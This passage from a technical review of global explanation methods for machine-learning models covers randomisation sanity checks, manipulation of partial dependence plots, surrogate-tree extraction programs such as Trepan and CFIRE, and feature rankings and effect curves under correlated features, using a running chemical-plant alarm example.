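The explanation should change in both cases. If the plant's extraction program still returned the temperature rule after the engineers randomised the weights, the rule could not have come from anything the network learned. Two methods for explaining image classifiers, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the model-randomisation check. A failure can be hard to see. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that a map of the edges in a picture can look like a sensible explanation although it has nothing to do with the model's decision.

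*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to copies of it with random weights, and accept a finding only if it differs clearly from the results for the copies. For probing, a technique that looks for information inside a network, the test removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. The same comparison would help with stability. If explanations of retrained networks overlap with each other by 0.9, and with explanations of random networks by 0.9 as well, the high score reflects the explanation method rather than the networks.

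These checks are necessary but not sufficient, since an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong.

The measures also need testing. *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested two measures that alter an input slightly and record the largest or the average change in its explanation. Zero means perfect stability. Both measures gave exactly zero, as expected, for explanations read directly from a decision tree. The researchers then replaced the explanations with random noise and expected a value of 1.0, but the measures gave 0.011 and 0.010, which would indicate almost perfect stability.

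Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the fault to how the measures select nearby inputs. It could also lie in how the software scaled the results, because under the published formulas two unrelated noise images should differ a great deal. Either way, a low number from such a tool is poor evidence of stability. The tests covered stability across similar inputs, but anyone comparing rankings across seeds can run the same check by first applying the measure to random rankings.

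### Resistance to manipulation

The empty explanations described so far were accidents or thought experiments. A company that wants approval for a model may have a reason to make the model's explanation misleading, so auditors also need explanations that resist manipulation.

Partial dependence plots are a common global explanation and a known target. Each plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. For every value v of the feature, a program writes v into all n records and averages the model's outputs:

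PD(v) = (1/n) · Σ f(v, other features of record i)

A partial dependence plot shows a model's average prediction as one feature is varied and the others are left unchanged. When features are correlated, this produces records that would never occur, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. The plot depends partly on the model's predictions for these records, which a developer can change with little effect on real customers. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) uses data on car insurance and criminal defendants to show that a discriminatory model can be altered to produce neutral-looking plots while keeping nearly all its predictions the same. In its guidelines, the association of US insurance regulators expects insurers that set prices with tree-based models to submit plots of how each feature relates to the outcome.

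Inspecting the model alone is not enough protection, because explanations can also be manipulated through the data. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) showed this for partial dependence plots in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that regrouping the values of a feature such as age or race can change its reported importance, and that a developer could do this deliberately to make a protected feature look unimportant.

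Stability tests do not catch any of this, because a manipulated plot can look the same every time. A more direct test is to build a model that secretly relies on a known feature and check whether the explanation identifies it. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) did this with credit-scoring and criminal-justice models that used a sensitive feature but directed attention to a decoy. SHAP and LIME assigned importance to the decoy, while the paper's own method assigned importance only to the sensitive feature. The result covers certain known attacks, and a developer could still design one against the new method.

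### Weighing the criteria

No explanation is likely to be best on every criterion, so someone has to decide which ones matter most. Liao and colleagues asked 35 XAI experts and 32 end users to rate twelve criteria from 1 to 5 for different uses. The end users, recruited online, owned financial assets and imagined using an AI investment adviser. The table gives some of the average ratings, experts first. "Stability" here means similar explanations for similar cases.

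| Criterion | Auditing a model | Supporting a decision | Judging what a model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 4.54 / 4.78 | 4.14 / 4.31 | 4.09 / 4.12 |
| Being open about the explanation's own limits | 4.43 / 4.28 | 4.11 / 4.38 | 4.40 / 4.06 |
| Completeness | 4.37 / 4.19 | 3.11 / 3.59 | 3.23 / 3.69 |
| Stability | 3.83 / 4.12 | 3.83 / 3.94 | 4.00 / 4.12 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.49 / 3.72 | 3.97 / 4.19 | 4.20 / 4.28 |
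| Short length | 3.03 / 2.62 | 3.31 / 2.84 | 4.00 / 3.12 |

The importance of completeness depended most on the use. Experts ranked it third of twelve for auditing and last for decision support, where the user usually cares about one prediction. For auditing, the closest of these uses to safety approval, both groups were willing to accept a longer and harder explanation if it was faithful and complete. Both also wanted explanations to make their limits clear, which Liao and colleagues say few current methods support. However, the ratings are opinions from a small sample of participants who imagined these tasks rather than doing them.

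Liao and colleagues suggest using such ratings as weights. An evaluator would score an explanation on each criterion, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. The total makes methods easy to compare, but high scores on some criteria can offset a disastrous score on another. For auditing, the twelve ratings averaged over both groups add up to 43.91, of which fidelity contributes 4.66. An explanation with no fidelity and full marks on everything else would therefore get 89 percent of the maximum score.

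The scores also have to be on a common scale. In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) rated five methods of explaining malware detection on stability, robustness and effectiveness. Robustness ran from −1 to 1 and the other two from 0 to 1, so anyone adding the scores would first have to decide how to weight a point on each scale.

For safety-critical uses, minimum thresholds are a better starting point. The plant's engineers could require an explanation to account for at least 95 percent of the network's alarms. The temperature rule accounts for 71 percent, so it would fail however short and stable it was. Evaluators could then use a weighted total to choose among the explanations that pass. The AI Act scoring by Sovrano and colleagues sets a minimum only for scope and averages the other criteria.

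Thresholds can hide problems as well. With 21 alarms, a 95 percent minimum lets one go unexplained, and that one could be the only sign of another hazard. Even an explanation that accounts for all 21 may, at 95 percent confidence, account for as few as 87 percent of the network's future alarms. An explanation is also more likely to pass by luck if engineers try ten extraction programs and report only the one that passes. Engineers should report how many programs they tried and list every alarm that the chosen explanation leaves out.

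## How rules and surrogate trees meet the criteria

The chemical plant's engineers have only 100 recorded cases, but they can run the network on as many invented cases as they like. Several programs that build surrogate trees do this, and treat the network's output for each invented case as the answer the tree should give.

### Trepan

The classic example is a program called Trepan. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, designed it to fix a weakness of ordinary tree-building programs, which run short of data as the tree grows. After a test on temperature, for instance, the plant's engineers would have 85 cases left, with only six alarms among them, from which to learn about pressure and flow. Trepan makes up the shortage with new inputs:

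1. Run the network on the training examples and label each one with the network's output.
2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
3. Pick the leaf where another test could raise fidelity the most.
4. If too few examples reach this leaf, invent more that satisfy all the tests above it, and run the network on them.
5. Choose the test that best separates the network's answers, and add a new leaf for each outcome.
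6. Go back to step 3 until the tree reaches its size limit, then return the version with the highest fidelity on held-out cases.

For step 3, Trepan gives each leaf N a priority:

priority(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

Here reach is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases. The plant's 85 cases at normal temperature have a priority of 0.85 × 6/85, or 0.06. This is the share of all cases that the tree still gets wrong. A dangerous state that makes up one input in 10,000 cannot have a priority above 0.0001, so Trepan may reach its size limit before dealing with it.

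The invented inputs have the same bias, because Trepan draws each feature's values from their distribution in the training examples. Craven wanted the highest fidelity where real data are likely to occur. He notes that sampling uniformly from all possible inputs is reasonable for someone who wants equal fidelity everywhere. Engineers who worry about rare states might prefer this, although they would probably need a larger tree.

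Craven tested Trepan on six classification tasks, drawing new inputs until at least 10,000 examples reached each leaf. Fidelity ranged from 89 percent for DNA sequences and telephone faults to 97 percent for voting records. For heart disease, fidelity was 96 percent, and the tree had about 11 tests. That tree classified 83 percent of patients correctly, compared with 75 percent for a standard tree trained directly on the records. Craven had chosen tasks on which networks do better than trees, so this advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

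Counting tests understates the complexity of some of these trees. A single Trepan test can check whether at least m of n conditions hold, such as at least two of "hot", "low pressure" and "high flow". One set of DNA trees had about 12 tests on average but 105 conditions.

Trepan did worse on a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Fidelity reached nearly 80 percent with the first test and barely rose as the tree grew to 31 tests. Craven attributes this to the network's many predictions close to zero, which often switched between "up" and "down" in ways the tree did not reproduce. Trading on the tree's predictions would still have earned almost as much as trading on the network's, because the tree got the large movements right. The same result would be less reassuring in a plant, where network outputs close to the alarm threshold still determine whether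 the plant shuts down or keeps running.

### What more samples can guarantee

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use simpler tests, each of which compares one feature with a cut-off, and prove a theorem about the resulting tree. Their method works as follows:

1. Fit a distribution P to the training inputs. P is a mixture of bell curves, each of which treats the features as independent.
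2. For each leaf, draw n new inputs from the part of P that satisfies the tests above it.
3. Run the model on these inputs.
4. Calculate how much each possible test would separate the model's answers, and keep the best one.
5. Split the leaf whose best test gains the most, and repeat until the tree reaches its size limit.

The gain from testing feature i at cut-off t is

G(i, t) = H(C) − H(C and x_i ≤ t) − H(C and x_i > t)

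H(C) = Pr[C] × (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²)

where C stands for the conditions that lead to the leaf, f is the model and y runs over its possible answers. H measures how mixed the answers are, and is zero when they are all the same. Before any test, the plant's network raises an alarm in 21 percent of cases, so H is 1 − (0.21² + 0.79²), or 0.33. A temperature test leaves 15 hot cases with identical answers and 85 others that contribute 0.11, for a gain of 0.22. The program would then draw, say, 1,000 new inputs at normal temperature. If P resembles the plant's records, about 70 of them would cause alarms, which is a much better basis for finding the second trigger than six.

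The theorem concerns T*, the tree that this procedure would build from unlimited samples. For any ε and δ, given enough samples, the extracted tree agrees with T* on at least 1 − ε of the inputs drawn from P, with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantees stability, since two extractions with enough samples will both come close to T*. The extracted tree may still have low fidelity, because T* has a limited size and may be a poor copy of the model.

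More samples cannot correct errors in T*, the tree that the exact procedure builds. For example, a network might raise an alarm when exactly one of two valves is open. Splitting on either valve alone leaves alarms and non-alarms as mixed as before, so every split has zero gain. The exact procedure therefore stops at a single leaf, which agrees with the network half the time. The theorem excludes exact ties like this one, but it still allows T* to be wrong about the model.

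In practice, fidelity was usually high. Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, a standard program that generates no new inputs, and got higher fidelity in all 12 comparisons. The table shows five of these comparisons. The first four scores are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the model's positive predictions that the tree reproduces with the share of the tree's positive predictions that match the model's.

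| Task | Model | Fidelity of the new trees | Fidelity of CART trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Skin disease | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Driving a simulated car up a hill | Control program | 81.3% | 78.6% |

The stability test compared ten trees extracted from one random forest that predicts diabetes. Nodes in the same position in each pair of trees counted as a match if both tested the same feature at the same cut-off. The baseline was an older method, "born-again trees", which also generates inputs but produces few that reach the deeper leaves.

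| Samples per leaf | New method, share of nodes that match | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Even with 20,000 samples, a third of the nodes differed, although comparing nodes is a strict measure for something as fragile as a decision tree. All ten trees were extracted from the same forest, so the experiment measures only the effect of the extraction program's random choices. Neither the experiment nor the theorem shows how much the tree would change if someone retrained the forest.

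### Readers and a physician

Bastani and colleagues also asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about the diabetes forest, using a tree with 31 nodes and a shorter list of rules. The students did at least as well with the tree. The largest reported difference was on a question about patients who take arthritis medication, which 91 percent answered correctly with the tree and 65 percent with the list. A reader using a list has to work out which earlier rules do not apply, whereas a tree shows this in its branches. The researchers could compute the forest's answers to four of the questions. The tree's answers matched all four, and the list's matched three.

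One branch of the tree covered patients over 50 with high cholesterol. It classed them as low risk if they had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and as high risk otherwise. A physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested that patients with them had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who might have helped them lower their risk. The records were consistent with this explanation, since patients in this group with no earlier visits had a significantly higher risk than patients with one. The forest had therefore made the same kind of mistake as the pneumonia models, and might have steered preventive care away from people who still needed it.

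The researchers found the same pattern in the forest, so it was not an artifact of the tree. A feature ranking would not have revealed it, since none of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features. Abdominal pain, for example, had almost no correlation with high risk among all patients (0.008) but a negative one in this group (−0.098). One weakness of the example is that the forest's test F1 score for predicting diabetes was only 0.24, so doctors already had good reason not to use it.

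### Merging local explanations into rules

Other programs start from explanations of single cases and combine them. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, describe one that builds the rules for each of a model's possible answers separately. For the plant's alarms, it would work like this:

1. Collect the inputs on which the network raises an alarm.
2. Run a local method, such as SHAP, on each one and keep every feature with more than 1 percent of the total importance.
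3. Find sets of features that occur together in at least 1 percent of these explanations. If low pressure never appears without high flow, keep the pair and drop pressure alone.
4. For each set, draw the smallest box around the values in the matching cases. If the box takes in too many cases without an alarm, use a small decision tree to divide it.
5. Choose boxes one at a time, starting with the one that covers the most alarms, until they cover as many as possible.

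Each box is a rule, such as "temperature between 310 and 340 degrees". CFIRE runs these steps with three local methods (SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients) and keeps the rules that agree with the network most often. In a large data set, the third step could remove a trigger that causes fewer than one in 100 alarms.

Müller and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of 14 data sets. They compared CFIRE with Anchors, which searches for a rule around each input, and with CEGA, which, like CFIRE, merges local explanations but handles only two-class tasks. They ran Anchors once with a limit of about as many rules as CFIRE and once without a limit. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the networks on five of the data sets, with the average number of rules in brackets.

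| Data set | CFIRE | Anchors, similar number of rules | Anchors, no limit | CEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.88 (3) | 0.70 (3) | 0.93 (13) | 0.57 (25) |
| Credit risk | 0.86 (14) | 0.56 (14) | 0.89 (68) | 0.20 (4) |
| Faults in steel plates | 0.76 (18) | 0.27 (18) | 0.84 (70) | 0.55 (43) |
| Spam email | 0.87 (9) | 0.45 (9) | 0.76 (22) | 0.29 (8) |
| Vehicle outlines | 0.55 (19) | 0.57 (19) | 0.61 (37) | – |

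CFIRE beat the limited version of Anchors on 13 of the 14 data sets. The unlimited version scored better than CFIRE on eight, but usually needed far more rules. CFIRE left at least one answer without a usable rule in 13 of the 700 networks, compared with 65 for unlimited Anchors and 564 for the limited version.

Müller and colleagues call this last metric completeness, but it does not measure how many inputs the rules cover. On a data set of wines, CFIRE's rules were right 85 percent of the time when they applied, yet the F1 score was only 0.66, largely because many wines fell outside every box. These gaps occur because CFIRE never extends a box beyond the cases in its data. For example, if the hottest recorded alarm was at 340 degrees, the rule does not apply at 350.

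The paper also reports that CFIRE is robust to the Rashomon effect, meaning that its scores varied little among the 50 networks for each task. Stability is a different property, because 50 sets of rules could all score 0.9 and have nothing else in common. The researchers could have compared the rules themselves, but did not report doing so.

The rules depend on the local method. For one network that predicts who will give blood, the rules from LIME describe donors as people who gave recently and have given a lot in total. The rules from integrated gradients describe donors only by their total, and use the time since the last donation to describe people who do not give. Both sets of rules have an F1 score of about 0.90, so neither is preferable on fidelity.

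Merging local explanations into global rules can also lose their guarantees. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) starts from sets of features that provably determine a model's prediction for one item, such as a paper in a citation network. The global rules built from these sets have no such guarantee. They matched the model perfectly on one artificial data set but had lower fidelity on a real citation data set.

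### Comparisons of many methods

Two recent studies compare a wider range of extraction programs, but on general benchmarks rather than systems in safety-critical use. In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) tested six programs, including Trepan, on eight data sets with 100 runs each. The tree-based programs had the highest fidelity and covered every input. Two programs that produce only rules, REFNE and RxREN, left some inputs uncovered. The researchers built the surrogates from the networks' test data and appear to have scored them on the same cases, which would inflate the fidelity figures.

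Their own program, CORTEX, tries to stop a surrogate from ignoring rare answers. It makes a mistake about class i more costly when the class is small:

cost of calling i "j" = (N_i + N_j) / N_i

where N_i and N_j are the numbers of cases in each class. With 21 alarms and 79 quiet cases, missing an alarm costs 100/21, or 4.8, and adding a false one costs 1.3. CORTEX would therefore label a leaf "alarm" if more than 21 percent of its cases were alarms, whereas an ordinary tree needs more than half. In a leaf with six alarms and 14 quiet cases, this recovers the six alarms but adds 14 that the network never raised. Overall fidelity falls, but engineers looking for hazards might accept that. CORTEX generally produced fewer and shorter rules than the other tree-based programs, but small changes to the input altered its answers more often.

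*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 methods on 67 real data sets and 11 simulations. No method was best at everything. For numerical predictions, trees with a small linear model in each leaf were closest to the forest on 23 of 28 data sets. For predicting categories, a program that selects rules from the forest's trees did best on average.

The study also checked whether each surrogate used the same features as the forest, and surrogates that did so often differed from the forest in their predictions. One method presents the forest's most typical tree as the explanation. In a simulation with eight relevant features and 92 irrelevant ones, this tree matched the forest's use of features better than any other surrogate, but its predictions were the furthest from the forest's. It was also very large, with up to 671 tests, and included all 92 irrelevant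 features. Another method found seven of the eight relevant features and no irrelevant ones, which would suit a scientist studying the data but not someone checking the forest.

Mairhöfer and colleagues left stability for future work. Some programs failed to run, and one gave results for only 13 of the 28 numerical data sets.

### Guarantees and measurements

Some strengths of rules and surrogate trees follow from how the programs work, while the evidence for others comes from a few experiments.

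| Criterion | What follows from the design | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | No minimum level | Often around 90 percent or higher, but near 80 percent for the exchange-rate network |
| An answer for every input | Trees always give one, while separate rules may not | Tree-based programs covered all inputs, and some rule programs did not |
| Rare alarms accounted for | No guarantee, and size limits work against it | These studies report no separate figure |
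| Stability when extraction is repeated | Bastani and colleagues' trees settle down as samples increase | Two-thirds of nodes matched, for one forest |
| Stability when the network is retrained | No guarantee | Schaaf and colleagues' ten mushroom trees agreed on about half the cases |
| Readability | The user can usually limit the size | Students understood a 31-node tree well |

Rules and trees do best on readability, but keeping them readable often lowers their fidelity. In *ReasonX* (2026), a tree with three levels of tests agreed with a more complicated model in 92 percent of cases. More levels would have raised this figure but made the rules longer.

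The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of retraining. A company that updates its network every month cannot tell from any of these studies whether last month's rules still describe the network.

Besides measuring average fidelity, an engineer can check each rule extracted from a particular network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* counts a rule as true only if it holds for every input. The rule "above the temperature limit, the network shuts the plant down" is therefore false if the network leaves the plant running in a single state above the limit, even if the rule held in all 15 recorded cases.

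## How feature rankings and effect curves meet the criteria

A single case can refute a rule but not a feature ranking, because "temperature matters most" does not predict any particular shutdown. The statement's meaning depends on how the ranking program measures importance, and the common methods measure different things.

### How the methods compute their results

Permutation importance is the increase in error from shuffling a feature:

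importance of j = average error with feature j shuffled − average error on the original records

SHAP becomes a global method when someone averages the sizes of a feature's contributions, ignoring their signs, over many records.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE, which divides a model's predictive success among the features. For each set of features S, it estimates

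v(S) = error of always giving the average prediction − error when the model knows only the features in S

A feature's SAGE value is the average increase in v when it joins the features already known, taken over every order in which the features could join. Suppose that knowing only the temperature reduces the error of a chemical plant's network by 0.6, knowing only the pressure reduces it by 0.5, and knowing both reduces it by 0.7. Temperature adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after pressure, so its SAGE value is 0.4. Pressure's SAGE value is 0.3, and the two values add up to 0.7. Removing one feature at a time would give scores of 0.2 and 0.1, because each feature can partly replace the other.

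Permutation importance and SAGE both use the true answers to score features. If a network's use of a feature causes as many mistakes as it prevents, the feature can score zero even though the network depends on it. Averaged SHAP values count any effect on the output but do not show whether a feature makes the predictions better or worse.

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by retraining models on several thousand sets of features and correlating each model's performance with the total importance of its features. SAGE had the highest correlation on three of five data sets, but permutation importance trailed it by at most 0.003. SAGE also helped find faulty inputs. When the researchers shifted the month by one in a bank's marketing data, the month's SAGE value fell sharply.

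Among effect curves, the partial dependence plot averages the model's outputs over all the records, with one feature set to each value in turn. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as an alternative:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
2. For each record in an interval, run the model with the feature at the interval's upper edge and again at its lower edge, leaving the other features unchanged.
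3. Average the differences between the two outputs within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right, then shift the curve so that its average is zero.

ALE also takes less computation, since it produces a whole curve with two model runs per record, whereas a partial dependence plot with 50 points requires 50 runs per record.

### Two correlated features

Suppose temperature and pressure in a plant's sealed vessel each have four levels and always rise together. The plant has four training records, one for each level. The network trained on them gives a danger score equal to the temperature level whenever the two features are at most one level apart. For other combinations, which never occurred in training, it happens to give a score of 10.

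| Temperature | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 | Pressure 3 | Pressure 4 | Partial dependence | ALE, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The recorded states lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the score rises by one with each temperature level. The partial dependence curve falls at first because it averages each whole row, including scores for a cold vessel at high pressure. ALE moves each record by only one level and shows the increase correctly. For the step from temperature 1 to 2, for example, it takes the record with both features at level 2 and compares the scores at the two temperatures, keeping pressure at level 2.

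Permutation importance uses the same unrealistic combinations. If the true danger equals the temperature level, shuffling temperature raises the average error by 3.2, and shuffling pressure raises it by 2.8. Pressure therefore looks almost as important as temperature, although it has no effect on the score in or near any recorded state. SHAP has the same problem because it usually fills in missing features from other records.

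*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy feature makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In the paper's simulations, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked these two above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. With linear models, it ranked the features in the correct order.

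Apley tested ALE and partial dependence curves on 50 neural networks, each trained on a new set of 200 records with two strongly correlated features. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

However, ALE leaves out the network's response to a hot vessel at low pressure, which a leak could cause. Partial dependence includes it but averages it with the other scores, so the engineers see a puzzling dip in the curve instead of a warning. The full grid of scores would be more useful to them than either curve.

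### Remedies for correlated features

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only in ways that its relationship with the other features allows. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) convert each feature to a bell-curve scale, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert the results back. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula describes how the features are related.

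A score calculated this way measures only the information that a feature does not share with the others. In the sealed vessel, temperature and pressure determine each other, so both would score zero. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider such underestimates as serious as the errors from unrealistic inputs. They propose scores based on ALE, the simplest of which is the variance of a feature's curve.

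| Score in the vessel example | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Shuffling within the observed relationship | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of the ALE curve | 1.25 | 0 |

In Zhu and Apley's own tests, the ALE scores ranked features similarly to permutation and Shapley methods when the model extrapolated well. When it extrapolated poorly, the ALE rankings were closer to the known effects and, with small training sets, varied less between repetitions. However, one version of the score can be too high for random forests because it counts small random jumps in their output as real effects.

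Zhu and Apley also object to requiring that scores add up to the variance of the model's output. Suppose a model adds two features that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.95. The features nearly cancel out, so the output's variance is only 0.1, and each feature would get a score of 0.05. If the correlation later broke down, either feature could change the output greatly.

Unrestricted shuffling can help engineers find hazards because a ranking based on the resulting output changes can reveal that a network uses a feature, even if it exaggerates the feature's importance in normal operation. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the average squared change in a model's output is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. This holds for the true average, but a small sample can miss a rare effect.

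### Effects that an average hides

An average can also hide a feature's effect when the features are unrelated. Suppose opening an inlet valve raises the network's danger score by 0.3 when the outlet is closed and lowers it by 0.3 when the outlet is open. If the outlet is open half the time, independently of the inlet, both the partial dependence curve and the ALE curve for the inlet are flat. Mean absolute SHAP values would still rank the inlet as important because they ignore the signs.

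A high rank and a flat curve are therefore a reason to look at individual cases. Engineers can draw a line for each record showing how its score changes with the inlet, and they would see half the lines rise and half fall. The lines form an individual conditional expectation plot, and their average is the partial dependence curve. These plots also use unrealistic inputs when features are correlated.

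Groups of cases can also depend on entirely different features. Hill, Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport*, developed a measure of how similar an explainer's results are across a data set:

globalness = W(P, U) / W(P_same, U)

Here P is the distribution of the explanations over the data, U is an even spread over all possible explanations, and P_same is the distribution when every case gets the same explanation. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other. A globalness of 1 means every case gets the same explanation, and 0 means the explanations are spread as evenly as possible.

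Hill and colleagues created a data set with two features and two equal clusters. One feature separated the classes in the first cluster, and the other separated them in the second. They then used each explainer to identify the more relevant feature for each case. SAGE gives the same answer for every case, so it could be right at most about half the time, and its accuracy was low. Integrated gradients, which explains cases individually, was the most accurate.

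Both features matter overall, so this does not make SAGE's ranking false, but the test required an answer for each case, which a global ranking cannot provide. On simpler data, a single explanation can be enough. For a network that predicted divorce from 54 survey questions, the more global methods generally did better on two of the three fidelity tests.

### Finding the features that matter

Scientists and engineers often use a ranking to select a few features and ignore the rest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the mathematical rules behind Shapley values do not guarantee a good selection.

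Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, compared SAGE with Shapley effects, which divide up the variation in a model's output instead of its predictive success. They used artificial data, so they knew which features were relevant. They used logistic regression on two data sets and the tree-based XGBoost on two others. From each data set they drew 100 random samples with replacement and checked whether the top features were the relevant ones and how similar the selections were across samples. They counted a stability score above 0.75 as excellent.

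The data sets differed in the number of cases in the smaller class for each feature:

| Model | Cases per feature | Stability, Shapley effects | Stability, SAGE | Correct set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | 0.81 | 0.74 | Not consistently |
| Logistic regression | 18 | 0.85 | 0.82 | More often |
| XGBoost | 100 | 0.73 | 0.74 | Almost never |
| XGBoost | 200 | 0.83 | 0.81 | Most of the time |

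Averaged SHAP values did worse with XGBoost. Even with 200 cases per feature, they rarely identified the correct set, and their stability was 0.69.

Neither good predictions nor stable selections showed that the selected features were correct. XGBoost had a perfect average AUC even on the data set where the methods almost never found the correct features. For logistic regression with five cases per feature, a method that adds one feature at a time had the highest stability, 0.88, but did not consistently find the correct set.

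The plant's data contain 20 dangerous cases and three features, or about seven cases per feature, so its engineers could not rely on such a selection. However, the study's thresholds may not apply to other data, because Wallsberger and colleagues used only four artificial data sets and left the effects of correlation, noise and missing values for future work.

### Curves and rankings in malware detection

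*Explainable AI in Android Malware Detection* (Yu, 2024), a master's thesis, compares four global methods on real apps: ALE, partial dependence, a ranking by the variance of the partial dependence curves, and the Morris method, which changes one feature at a time from various starting points. The table shows the average overlap between the most important features in 20 runs.

| Method | Support vector machine | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
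|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 100% | 82% | 100% | 87% |
| Partial dependence | 100% | 87% | 100% | 89% |
| Variance of partial dependence | 22% | 22% | 100% | 18% |
| Morris | 94% | 72% | 97% | 91% |

ALE and partial dependence were perfectly stable for two models but not for random forests and neural networks. Training a random forest or neural network normally involves random choices, so retraining probably caused much of the variation. The poor results for the variance ranking show that the way a program turns curves into a ranking can matter as much as the curves.

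Yu also removed the top features to see whether the models got worse. ALE, partial dependence and Morris all scored 100 percent on this test, but it was easy to pass because Yu kept removing more features, starting with 30, until performance fell far enough. That took 100 features for ALE and 120 for the other two. Running the models on the selected features alone gave stronger evidence. XGBoost's accuracy stayed at 98.89 percent with the features chosen by partial dependence.

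### Additive models

An additive model, such as the pneumonia model with 46 graphs and ten heat maps, adds up its features' separate contributions, so the effect curves are the model. An explainable boosting machine builds its curves from many small decision trees, and a neural additive model uses a small neural network for each feature.

Apley shows that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, both partial dependence and ALE recover those functions, apart from a constant. The curves' fidelity is therefore exact. Unrealistic inputs do not distort the curves, since each feature's effect is the same whatever the values of the other features. For a model that predicts probabilities, the curves usually add up on a transformed scale, so the same step on a curve can change the probability by different amounts for different patients.

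Exact fidelity does not make the curves stable. If temperature and pressure always have the same value, these three models give identical predictions:

2 × temperature

temperature + pressure

2 × pressure

Training with different seeds could produce any of these models, and each set of curves would describe its own model perfectly. The models would make different predictions if the vessel leaked.

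Some training methods penalise large weights, which can settle the choice. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, so an equal split gets the smallest penalty (1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0²). Lasso penalises their absolute size, so all three get the same penalty. An equal split is more stable, but it does not show which feature causes the danger.

The evidence from linear models, the simplest additive models, is mixed. In Gan and colleagues' large study of feature rankings, linear models were not reliably more stable than complicated models. Wallsberger and colleagues found that the method of selecting features for logistic regression also affected stability. With 18 cases per feature, stability was 0.94 when the method searched for the best set and 0.67 when it added one feature at a time.

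Explainable boosting machines and neural additive models fit flexible curves, which can divide an effect between correlated features in even more ways, so there is little reason to expect them to be more stable. A company can check the stability of its own model by retraining it with ten random seeds and plotting the ten curves for each feature on one graph.

### Verdict on each criterion

| Criterion | Feature rankings | Effect curves | Additive models |
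|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Correlated features can distort the scores | ALE is better than partial dependence for recorded states | Exact |
| Completeness | Can list every feature but not when it matters | Can miss effects that depend on other features | Complete |
| Stability | Varies with the method, model and data | High for malware detection, but lower for models with random training | Not guaranteed when features are correlated |
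| Readability | A short list is easy to read | One curve is easy to read, but many pairs are not | Depends on the number of curves |

A reader could miss how the plant's second trigger, low pressure with high flow, works. A ranking could include both features but would not show that they act together. If flow is high in a fifth of cases and the features are unrelated, the partial dependence curve for pressure would show alarms in 15 percent of cases at normal pressure and 32 percent at low pressure. The engineers would learn from the curve that low pressure matters, but not that it causes an alarm only when flow is high.

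A plot of both features together would show the combination. With three features there are three pairs to plot, but with 46 there are 1,035, so someone has to choose which to look at.

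## How concept-based explanations meet the criteria

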